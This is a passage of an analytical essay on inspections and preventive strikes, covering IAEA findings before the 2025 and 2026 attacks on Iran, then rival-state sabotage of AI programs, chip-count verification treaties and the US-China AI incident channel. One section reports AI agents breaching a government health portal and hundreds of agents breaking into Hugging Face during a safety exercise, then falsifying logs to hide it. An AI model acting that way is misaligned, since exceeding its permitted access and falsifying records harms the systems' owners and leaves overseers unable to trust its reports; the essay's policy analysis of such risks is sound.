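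The Iran nuclear deal's procedure for investigating breaches combined jawboning, or pressing a party to comply, with deadlines and a final penalty. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected mainly that some of the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles. The procedure could not settle an objection to the deal's terms, and the United States did not try to use it.

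Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and described this as a response to the American withdrawal. In February 2021 it stopped carrying out its commitments under the deal, including the wider inspections, and that April it began enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent usual for weapons. Britain, France and Germany had used the dispute procedure in 2020 but waited five years before taking the complaint to the Security Council. Israel was never a party to the deal, so it had no seat on the joint commission and no commitments under the deal to lose.

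### The board's finding and the attack of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-member board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. It was the first such finding in twenty years, and 19 members voted for it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *IAEA Adopts Resolution on Iran's Failure to Fulfill Nuclear Inspection Obligations*. Israel attacked Iran the next day.

The board gave its reasons in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at undeclared places, and Iran had never credibly explained them. The agency had concluded that three of these places belonged to a secret program that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had kept material or contaminated equipment from the program at one of the undeclared places until 2018, and the agency did not know where they had gone. The board was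 also concerned about how quickly Iran was accumulating highly enriched uranium.

The breach was therefore a failure to account for past work, and the board did not find that Iran was building a bomb. In an interview that LaPresse (2025) reported five days after the attack, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the agency could not say that Iran was making a systematic effort to build a weapon. According to the Lieber Institute analysis, US intelligence agencies had gone further in March and assessed that Iran was not building one, but they added that its stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons.

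The managerial process was still under way. The board postponed the formal report to the Security Council that normally follows such a finding, and it expressed support for the talks between the United States and Iran, whose sixth round was due on 15 June. Iran was defiant at first and, according to DW, announced a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at Fordow, its underground plant. But the Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026) notes that inspectors were due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June, and that the attack prevented the visit.

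Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran could otherwise have produced a nuclear weapon "in a very short time". Israel's defense minister said that Iran was more exposed to attack than ever. Accounts differ on whether the threat or the opportunity mattered more. Monash Lens reports that Israel had intercepted proof of successful weapons experiments. NDTV reports that Israel struck because it saw a strategic opportunity, and that it had no new intelligence that Iran was about to produce a weapon. Netanyahu's own dates fit the second account better. In a televised address covered by Ynet News' *Netanyahu*, he said that he had given the order in November 2024 and first planned the attack for late April, so he had evidently decided on it long before the board voted.

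Diplomacy may even have added to the pressure to attack. According to The Nightly's *Benjamin Netanyahu decided on Iran war last year*, Israeli officials worried that an American deal would still leave Iran able to get a bomb eventually. A government that expects a bad deal has a reason to strike before anyone signs it. The upcoming talks had probably also made Iran less watchful, according to the Lieber Institute analysis.

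American bombers joined the campaign on the night of 21 to 22 June and struck Fordow and two other sites. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defense, to help Israel. A ceasefire followed on 24 June.

### Inspection after the bombing

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attack began and withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On the first day of the attack, Iran's foreign minister wrote that his country would take special measures to protect its nuclear material. Grossi replied that Iran must declare any transfer. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. The IAEA reported in September 2025 that, despite its attempts to return, Iran had let inspectors into only one facility, the nuclear power plant at Bushehr. The agency normally aims to check highly enriched uranium once a month, but it had seen none of Iran's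 for more than two and a half months.

Iran proposed requiring inspectors to request each visit to an undamaged site and negotiate separately over the damaged ones. The IAEA answered that Iran could not suspend its legal obligations, but offered to adapt its own methods to Iran's security concerns.

In May 2025, a month before the attack, two inspectors at Fordow took home pages of a form that partly described the plant's interior. The agency noticed the mistake, returned the pages within two weeks and said that they contained nothing that compromised security. After the bombing, Iran refused to accept the two inspectors again. The agency may well have been right about the pages, but Iran now saw an ordinary mistake as possible help to an attacker. Rudaw reported that Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's nuclear organization, went further and said that Grossi's procrastination had "paved the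 way" for Israel. According to Ynet News' *IAEA chief, after Iran threat*, Grossi told CNN that the agency's findings "cannot serve as a basis for any military ...".

Britain, France and Germany took their complaint to the Security Council in August 2025, and the old UN sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China denied that the move was valid. Iran and the IAEA had meanwhile agreed on steps toward resuming inspections. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that the agency's board passed another resolution in November demanding cooperation and information about the enriched uranium, and that Iran formally canceled the agreement in response. The board's pressure had thus led Iran to withdraw the limited access that inspectors had just negotiated. By late February 2026, inspectors had visited nearly all the undamaged facilities at least once but none of the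 bombed ones, according to CFJC Today's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*.

### The attack of February 2026

The United States and Iran held three rounds of talks in February 2026, mediated by Oman. The third took place in Geneva on 26 February. Al-Monitor's *US, Iran resume nuclear talks as Trump ratchets up war threats* (2026) quotes the Omani foreign minister, who announced "significant progress" and said technical talks would follow in Vienna the next week. The United States and Israel attacked on 28 February, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

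*Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that Iran had offered to pause enrichment, accept monitoring and stop accumulating enriched uranium gas. President Trump said on 27 February that he was "not happy" with how Iran was negotiating, and American officials later said that Iran had not been serious. *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, an Arms Control Association analysis, argues that the American negotiators' lack of technical knowledge led them to misrepresent Iran's position to Trump. The association campaigns for negotiated limits, so it is likely to judge the talks generously. But the Omani mediator was also hopeful, and the two sides had agreed to meet again.

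American leaders gave several reasons for attacking. Trump said that Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear program and was developing missiles that could soon reach the United States. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth emphasized Iran's missiles and drones, which he said would shield a future bomb. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the United States knew Israel was going to attack, expected Iran to retaliate against American forces, and chose to strike first. In Rubio's argument, the threat was imminent because an ally planned to attack. If lawyers accepted this argument, two allies could create grounds for self-defense by deciding that one of them would attack.

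Inspectors could not confirm the nuclear claim or fully rule it out. On 27 February the IAEA reported that it could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium. It put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent at 440.9 kilograms. According to PBS, Grossi had said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to make them. On 2 March he said the agency saw no structured program to make nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association notes that satellite pictures showed no renewed enrichment and that the first days of bombing largely spared the nuclear sites.

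Other motives were at least as important. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Israel and Saudi Arabia lobbied for weeks, and that the Saudi crown prince publicly supported diplomacy while privately urging an attack. Reuters' *Trump approved Iran operation after Netanyahu argued for joint killing of Khamenei* reports that the chance to kill Khamenei helped persuade Trump. According to Outlook Business' *What Happened Before Strike on Iran?*, intelligence that Khamenei and his advisers were about to meet also affected the timing of the attack.

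The war did little to resolve questions about Iran's nuclear program. In June 2026, after three months of fighting, the IAEA's assessment had hardly changed, according to The Algemeiner's *First IAEA Report on Iran's Nuclear Program Since February Shows Little Change*. On 9 September the agency's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, a step it had put off the day before Israel's first attack. Russia and China voted against and can veto any new sanctions. An analyst quoted in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) called the exercise futile.

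In November the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan enrichment plant, which its inspectors should have visited on 13 June 2025 but had still not seen (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). On 19 November Grossi told the board that his inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the past quarter (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). The United States, one of the two states that had bombed the other nuclear sites, joined three European governments in accusing Iran of "stonewalling". The four said that no technical reason prevented inspectors from returning. Iran's ambassador had said in September that his country would cooperate only as far as safety allowed.

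### When states attack nuclear programs

A few famous cases cannot show what usually leads to such attacks. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Including attacks that were considered but not carried out was important because attacks are rare, and a list of them alone would leave out governments that came close but held back.

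They found that a state was more likely to attack, or consider attacking, if it had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, and if the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged. In their main result, the coefficient for earlier violent conflict was positive, at 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006. The estimate is almost three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Other researchers later reproduced the figure from the original data and code, which rules out a calculation error but does not test the result on new cases.

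Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor concern about international condemnation deterred attackers. This fits the case of Israel, which bombed Syria's reactor in 2007 even though the Security Council had unanimously condemned it in Resolution 487. Their finding seems to conflict with Appel's finding that leaders escalate less often when the law prohibits it. Both may be right, because Appel studied international crises in general, while Fuhrmann and Kreps studied governments that feared a rival's nuclear weapon, to which criticism mattered little by comparison.

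Iran was autocratic and its interests clashed with Israel's for decades before 2025, but the two countries first exchanged fire directly in April 2024, according to The Jerusalem Post. Israel bombed Iran's nuclear plants fourteen months later. The attack is consistent with the study, but a single case cannot confirm it. The study also depends on what historians have been able to learn. Its data are more likely to include a plan discussed in a democracy that later opened its archives than one discussed in a closed state, and they would omit a government that ruled out an attack early because it expected condemnation.

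### Delay, irrelevance or occasion

Inspections might have delayed these attacks, made no difference to them, or provided an occasion for them. At first glance, the timing seems to support the third possibility, because four of the five attacks came soon after inspectors or the IAEA board had issued a finding. The exception was Osirak, where the latest inspection had taken place months earlier.

| Attack | Latest finding | Gap | What is known about the decision |
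|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 16 December 1998 | UNSCOM reported that Iraq was not cooperating | 1 day | The United States had called off an attack in November |
| Iraq, 20 March 2003 | Inspectors reported progress and asked for months more | 13 days | Troops had been gathering since 2002 |
| Iran, 13 June 2025 | The IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance | 1 day | Netanyahu gave the order in November 2024 |
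| Iran, 28 February 2026 | The IAEA could not verify whether enrichment had stopped | 1 day | Intelligence about a leaders' meeting affected the timing |

In 1998 the finding was clearly the occasion for the attack, because the United States had made the attack depend on whether Iraq cooperated with inspectors, and Butler reported that it had not. The evidence for 2025 is weaker. According to NDTV, Netanyahu chose the date about two weeks in advance, when the board's June meeting was already scheduled, so he may have expected a useful finding. But Trump's 60-day deadline for Iran also ran out on 12 June, and the next talks were three days away. The finding made the attack easier to defend, and a clean report might have made it harder, but an order given seven months earlier cannot have been a response to the finding. In 2026 the meeting of Iran's leaders explains the date of the attack better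 than the IAEA's report does.

A good deal of evidence supports the view that inspection was irrelevant to the decision to use force. Israel bombed Osirak after inspectors had accounted for the fuel, and the United States invaded Iraq while inspectors were reporting progress. The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026 both interrupted talks whose next meeting was already scheduled. The attackers feared what a state might do later, which inspectors could not settle by describing what it had at present. Israel also risked little by damaging the treaties that gave inspectors their access, because it had not joined them.

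A list of attacks makes inspection look ineffective because it leaves out the times inspection helped to prevent one. Israel's military planned to attack Iran in early 2012 while its cabinet and intelligence agencies were divided, according to TPT, but no attack followed. The 2015 deal then gave inspectors much better access, and Israel did not bomb Iran's nuclear plants while the deal's limits were in force. Israel considered bombing them in October 2024 but chose other targets, The Jerusalem Post reports. The clearest case is from November 1998, when Clinton called off a raid on Iraq after it promised to let inspectors work, although this delayed an attack by only a month.

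Each of these restraints has other possible explanations. American opposition probably mattered more than inspection in 2012, and Israel's chances of success improved greatly in 2024 after it weakened Iran's air defenses and Iran's allies in Lebanon. Other plans may have ended in unrecorded conversations, so researchers cannot tell how often inspection prevented an attack. They can only examine well-documented decisions for evidence that an inspector's report, or the prospect of one, changed anyone's mind.

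Attacks interrupted inspections in both countries. Iraq kept inspectors out for almost four years after the 1998 bombing, and by November 2026 Iran had kept them away from its bombed sites for seventeen months. In both countries, a second attack came before inspectors could resolve what the first had left uncertain. According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms of Iran's most highly enriched uranium remains at one site, but it cannot check. A government that wants to bomb Iran again can cite this uncertainty, while Iran can give the two attacks as its reason for not resolving it.

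## Striking a rival's AI program

Iraq and Iran had both promised by treaty not to build nuclear weapons, so the governments that bombed them could cite that promise, as well as the threat, to justify their strikes. Some strategists now expect states to attack a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) program, although no state has made a comparable promise about AI.

### The case for sabotage and its critics

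In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to get superintelligence first. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities in every area of strategic importance. The three call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, a name that recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

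In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney break the argument into steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. The first state with superintelligence could use it to build better AI and weapons until even a nuclear-armed rival could not resist. China would rather risk war than accept that, and the United States would negotiate limits on AI rather than fight. Both would then develop AI slowly, each under threat of sabotage by the other.

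Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, ranks the actions China might take by severity, drawing partly on the original paper. The mildest are cyberattacks on data centers and on training runs, the long computations that produce an AI system. Covert physical sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut fiber-optic cables, and frequent assassinations of leading researchers come next, followed by conventional missile strikes that could destroy data centers and the power grid. The most extreme are tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and high-altitude nuclear explosions that would wreck electronics across the continental United States. Delaney thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. All of these actions are preventive if the aim is to stop a rival from gaining a capability.

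Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and nobody has agreed how much progress is too much. A state can see missiles coming and knows who fired them, but it may miss a hidden data center or blame the wrong country for a cyberattack. Sabotage may also fail, because the victim can rebuild or move its training elsewhere. The victim can also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer to accept the risk of American dominance rather than risk such retaliation.

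*Superintelligence Strategy*'s defenders answered some of these points in the comments under the article. They suggested that one clear danger sign would be thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, and they expected such a project to take months, long enough for a rival to notice and disrupt it. Advanced AI also still depends on large, vulnerable concentrations of chips. Delaney adds that vague threats can deter too. Russia does not know exactly which aerial incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, but the uncertainty still restrains it.

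*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that deterrence is promising but doubts that it could permanently halt AI progress. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only missiles could still threaten them, which would be dangerously unstable.

Delaney roughly estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it. If it does, he sees a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. The product of the three, about 25 percent, is his estimate of the chance that deterrence will work roughly as described. The same figures imply about a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that the attacks will cause such a delay and the United States will not back down. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that someone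 can argue for deterrence and still expect a good deal of fighting.

### No treaty to manage

No treaty in force limits how powerful an AI system a state may develop. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the United States and China agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. That agreement covers one use of AI and does not limit which systems either country may build. President Trump said at a summit in November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

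A state that bombed a rival's data center would therefore be breaking the prohibition on force to stop conduct that broke no treaty. To justify the strike, it would have to claim self-defense. In *Attacking Big Data*, the Lieber Institute's summary of a book chapter from 2024, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen considered whether the United States could make this claim against China. They concluded that it could not, because China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack.

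Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, called the threat to sabotage AI projects "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that this criticism confuses self-defense with aggression, because pursuing dominance through superintelligence can itself be considered an act of war.

Corn and Jensen have the better legal argument. Article 51 of the UN Charter refers to an armed attack, and a company that trains an AI model has not attacked anyone. Even the looser test that some lawyers applied to Israel's attack on Iran requires an enemy that has irrevocably committed to attack. Supporters of a strike could plausibly say that they were about to lose their last chance for an effective defense. But they would have to infer the intention to attack from the capability alone, whereas Israel also had Iranian leaders' threats as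 evidence.

The lack of a treaty also weakens jawboning. American diplomats could cite the ABM Treaty when they asked the Soviet Union to explain the radar at Krasnoyarsk. A government that asked China to explain a large training run would have no treaty to cite, and China could truthfully reply that it had broken no rule.

Governments may hold back more out of habit than because arguments persuade them. Wildeford and Delaney observe that states now treat AI training as normal and legitimate, and missile attacks on data centers as unacceptable. This gives some support to the presumption that states are inclined to comply with the ban on force. It does not show that the law causes the restraint, because the two leading AI powers also have nuclear weapons and good reason to fear a war with each other.

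### When sabotage counts as force

The law is much less clear about cyber sabotage than about bombing. Corn and Jensen think data poisoning, secretly corrupting the data an AI system learns from, is unlikely to amount to a use of force. The same goes for most cyber operations, including some that disrupt a system or deny its owner access to it. The usual test case for operations that cause physical damage is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iranian enrichment centrifuges. Many commentators consider it a use of force, but no state has claimed that it was.

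| Action against an AI program | Is it a use of force? |
|---|---|
| Corrupting training data | Unlikely, according to Corn and Jensen |
| Temporarily disrupting a data center by cyberattack | Usually not |
| Destroying equipment by cyberattack | Disputed |
| Bombing a data center | Yes |

An operation that falls short of force may still be illegal. Customary international law forbids a state to use coercion to intervene in matters that another state has the right to decide for itself. Corn and Jensen argue that whether data poisoning breaks this rule depends mainly on the saboteur's aim. An operation meant to dictate China's choices could be unlawful coercion. But they conclude that carefully designed operations could slow China's progress without breaking any rule, since international law does not forbid sabotage as such. They add that they are not recommending such operations.

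Legal ambiguity could therefore help cause an attack on an AI program, though it could hardly help cause a plainly preventive air raid. A cautious legal adviser might approve corrupting a rival's data but object to a missile strike, and a government that would not openly break the law might then order the sabotage. The target's leaders may not recognize the distinction. If corrupted data ruined a training run that had taken years of work, they would be thinking about their losses and who might do it again, and they might respond with the first unmistakable use of force.

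A useful check on the lenient reading is to apply it to both sides. An American official who accepts it would have to accept that China could lawfully corrupt American companies' training data. The 2018 warning that Wildeford and Delaney cite suggests the United States would treat a serious cyberattack very differently, although that warning concerned damaging attacks and was not a legal opinion about data poisoning.

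Governments also have not agreed on which AI projects would justify alarm. The meaning of "armed attack" is uncertain, but the term at least appears in the Charter, whereas "dangerous AI project" is not a legal term. Delaney regards even automated AI research as a fuzzy line, because AI can take over research gradually. A leading state could exploit this by adding computing power in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. A rival that feared missing its chance might then attack at a point the leader had not thought dangerous.

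Delaney suggests that sabotage could show where the line is. China would probably start with cyberattacks and leave time for negotiation before doing anything worse. This works only if the United States realizes that China was responsible and understands why it attacked. In the managerial model, governments would agree on the line through discussion first, at much lower risk.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

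Limited capacity explains very little about a decision to bomb, but it explains more about the actions of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks online with little supervision. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that in 2026 Australia said an agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had breached a government health data portal. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had also broken into Hugging Face, an online platform for AI developers, during a safety exercise, then falsified logs to hide what they had done. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, a Brazilian report, also mentions intrusions into US government websites and says that similar reports about other laboratories followed.

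These were failures of control, and there is no sign that the US government ordered any of them. International law does not normally hold a state responsible for a private company's actions unless the state directed or controlled them. But a government that discovers an intruder in its systems does not know at first who sent it, and software that enters a ministry's network and falsifies the logs behaves much as a foreign intelligence service would.

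Australia is an American ally and had little reason to suspect an attack. China might react differently if an American agent entered a military network during a crisis over Taiwan, and so might the United States if a Chinese agent shut down a hospital. The government that has to explain the intrusion may know less about it than the victim does, because it would first have to ask the company, which may be unsure.

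The managerial remedy fits this problem well. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would also need a shared threshold for notifying each other and probably some dedicated technical staff. This is ordinary administrative capacity, similar to what many parties to the Montreal Protocol lacked when they were unable to collect data on CFCs.

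Better reporting would also give states a new excuse. A state that had deliberately attacked a rival's data center could blame a runaway agent. Investigators could ask for the company's records, and an honest government would have reason to share at least some of them. The Hugging Face intrusion shows why those records might not settle the matter. If the agents had altered the logs, a government acting in good faith could hand over false evidence. The excuse would work only for cyber operations. A government could not plausibly blame an AI agent for an air raid unless it had given agents control of its weapons.

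### Counting chips and calculations

Most proposals for AI transparency focus on computing power. Training the most advanced systems takes thousands of specialized chips, which few companies can make. Inspectors could count these chips much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty, borrowed principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention for this purpose.

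Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a more detailed draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Their draft would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The limit is strict by recent standards, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

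To make the limits verifiable, Scher and colleagues propose prohibiting anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, and authorities would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips to check whether they were training new systems or only running existing ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking.

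Suppose, as a rough estimate, that each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Sixteen chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster could not easily complete a prohibited run. But the same chips would reach 10²² in about a week, so inspectors who only counted chips could not enforce the approval rule for smaller runs. A cheating government could also connect a hundred such clusters, with chips costing about $50 million in total. Together they could in theory reach 10²⁴ in a week, though slow connections between sites would make the run take longer.

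Counting training operations becomes less informative as training methods improve. In a few years, a system trained with 10²⁴ operations may be much more capable than one trained with the same number today. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, and check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Detecting forbidden research is much harder than finding a building full of chips. A researcher can have an important idea without buying anything, and people may disagree about whether the idea counts as forbidden research.

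Chip monitoring could also expose a state to spying and attack, a problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. Inspectors with permanent access to a data center could learn trade secrets and military applications, and an attacker could use a complete register of chips as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk of leaks. On-chip devices that reported only whether a run was allowed could reduce what inspectors learn about the work, but the chips' location would still be useful to an attacker.

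Supporters of deterrence by sabotage may regard this exposure as an advantage. Delaney lists policies that suit their aims: building data centers in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can see what a project is doing. In the managerial model, by contrast, states accept inspection because they expect it to make them safer. A government is unlikely to admit inspectors if its own safety depends on its rival being able to destroy what they inspect.

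Monitoring could still help both approaches. Delaney argues that a standoff cannot last unless each side is confident that the other has no secret project, since otherwise each has a reason to cheat first. He therefore recommends research on verification whatever one thinks of sabotage.

### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China held their first high-level discussion of AI's dangers in Woodside, California, in 2023. The Los Angeles Times reports that a follow-up meeting in Switzerland in 2024 went badly, with the Chinese delegation dismissing American fears of runaway AI as academic and turning to US export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks.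 Officials revived the idea of an emergency channel in May 2026, after the American company Anthropic introduced Mythos, an AI model with powerful hacking abilities.

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". InfoCom's Greek report, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), notes that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other.

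Those questions were still largely open two months later. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as under development. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before leaving for China that the talks would also cover how to test advanced models and keep human judgment in control. Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them.

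Bessent also said the two sides agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that neither side would launch a "major military operation" without a person involved. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. Even if both sides keep it, it offers no protection against a preventive strike, because a head of government normally orders such a strike personally.

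The channel could do more about accidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organization, told VOA that it would probably cover incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thought both leaders should quickly learn of an incident affecting nuclear command. If a company lost control of its AI agents, a prompt message saying so might stop the other government from retaliating against an attack nobody had ordered.

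A suspected secret AI project is not an incident in this sense, because nothing has yet gone wrong. The September announcement gives neither side a right to ask about the other's training runs or a duty to answer. The new AI dialogue could become something like the Standing Consultative Commission, since it brings officials together regularly and already covers risks, but there are no treaty limits for them to discuss.

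Competition also limits what either side will say. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further tightened China's access to advanced chips. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China threatened countermeasures and that the summit produced no major breakthrough. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could support. He still thought talking could help both governments understand the risks. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

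### A treaty that includes disruption

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would supply the missing limits. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and make up the Executive Council that governs the agreement. The council could add members later. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections, and each of the two governments could also verify compliance using its own intelligence. This arrangement combines the joint management of Cold War arms control with a wider membership.

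The draft also provides for coercion. States would control exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment. They could use economic sanctions and visa bans to pressure a state that refused to cooperate, and could disrupt its development of superintelligence if these measures failed. Scher and colleagues want the agreement to cover every country because they expect another developer would catch up within a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped.

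Downs and colleagues would expect a treaty this demanding to need strong enforcement. It would require both leading powers to give up a technology they consider vital to their economies and armed forces, and the United States to give up its lead as well. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Their plan to introduce it in stages, starting with modest steps, is closer to the managerial model's idea of obligations that grow over time.

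Disrupting a rival's AI program by force would raise a serious legal difficulty. Corn and Jensen treat the affected state's consent as a further exception to the ban on force. The parties might therefore try to consent in advance to specified measures on their own territory, but a state that never joined would not have consented. Quincy Wright raised the same objection to the OAS's role in the Cuban quarantine. Article 103 of the UN Charter also gives Charter obligations priority over other treaty obligations, so the coalition would still need the Security Council's authorization or a valid claim of self-defense before it bombed a non-member.

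China and the United States both have a veto on the Security Council. If they agreed to act against a smaller state, they could seek authorization, though Russia, Britain and France could each still block it. If one accused the other, the accused government could veto any authorization and would also help govern the body responsible for the treaty. The draft's coercive powers are therefore easiest to use against states with little power, while the disputes most likely to start a major war would have to be settled by negotiation.

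### A suspected secret training run

A hypothetical case can show what such machinery would change. State A discovers from satellite images and sales records that a company in state B has put 100,000 advanced chips in an unannounced data center. A fears that B is training a system to automate AI research. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the center could pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than three hours. A training run a thousand times larger than that limit would take about four months.

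Suppose first that there is no AI treaty. B says the chips serve ordinary commercial customers. It does not have to let anyone check, and it has sound business reasons to keep visitors out. A cannot tell whether there is a run or when it began, so it does not know how much time is left. Some of A's officials want to wait for better intelligence. Others argue for a cyberattack, which the government's lawyers think they can defend as falling short of force.

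If A sabotages the center and B was telling the truth, A has damaged an innocent business and given B a reason to move its computers underground. If B was lying, B loses some weeks or months and learns that A can get into its systems. Either way, B may at first blame a third country or a faulty AI agent. Once B identifies A, it must decide whether to retaliate, and the incident channel would at best let it ask A for an explanation.

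Now suppose that both states belong to a treaty like the draft. The treaty's greatest advantage is that A does not have to prove what B is training, because keeping more than 16 such chips outside a monitored facility is itself a breach. Outsiders can check whether the chips are present, just as they could check the location of the radar at Krasnoyarsk. A can demand an inspection. If B is honest, it can register the center, let inspectors confirm that the center is only running existing systems, and continue to use it.

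The treaty cannot prevent B from crossing the 10²⁴ limit, which takes hours, but it might stop the larger run before it finishes if someone complains early enough. Under the Iran deal's 24-day limit for access disputes, a complaint on the first day would leave about three months to stop the run. A complaint in the last three weeks might lead to an inspection only after B had finished. Inspectors could then confirm the breach, but the trained system would be a file that B could copy and hide.

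B might also refuse the inspection. A would take this as evidence of cheating, although, as in the strike-threshold example, a refusal is weaker evidence if innocent states often refuse too. B could say that it feared the inspectors would help A plan an attack, and that fear would be more reasonable because the treaty itself allows states to disrupt AI projects. The run would probably finish before sanctions worked. Sanctions might not change B's decision at all if it believed that superintelligence would make it safe from all its enemies, since, as in the repeated-game example, a large enough prospect of immunity can cancel the threat of later punishment.

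A would then have documentary proof of a breach, which its allies would believe more readily than its intelligence alone. That could give A enough support to make B back down or to make a strike politically possible. Bombing the data center would still violate the prohibition on force unless B had validly consented to such measures when it joined the treaty or the Security Council had authorized them.
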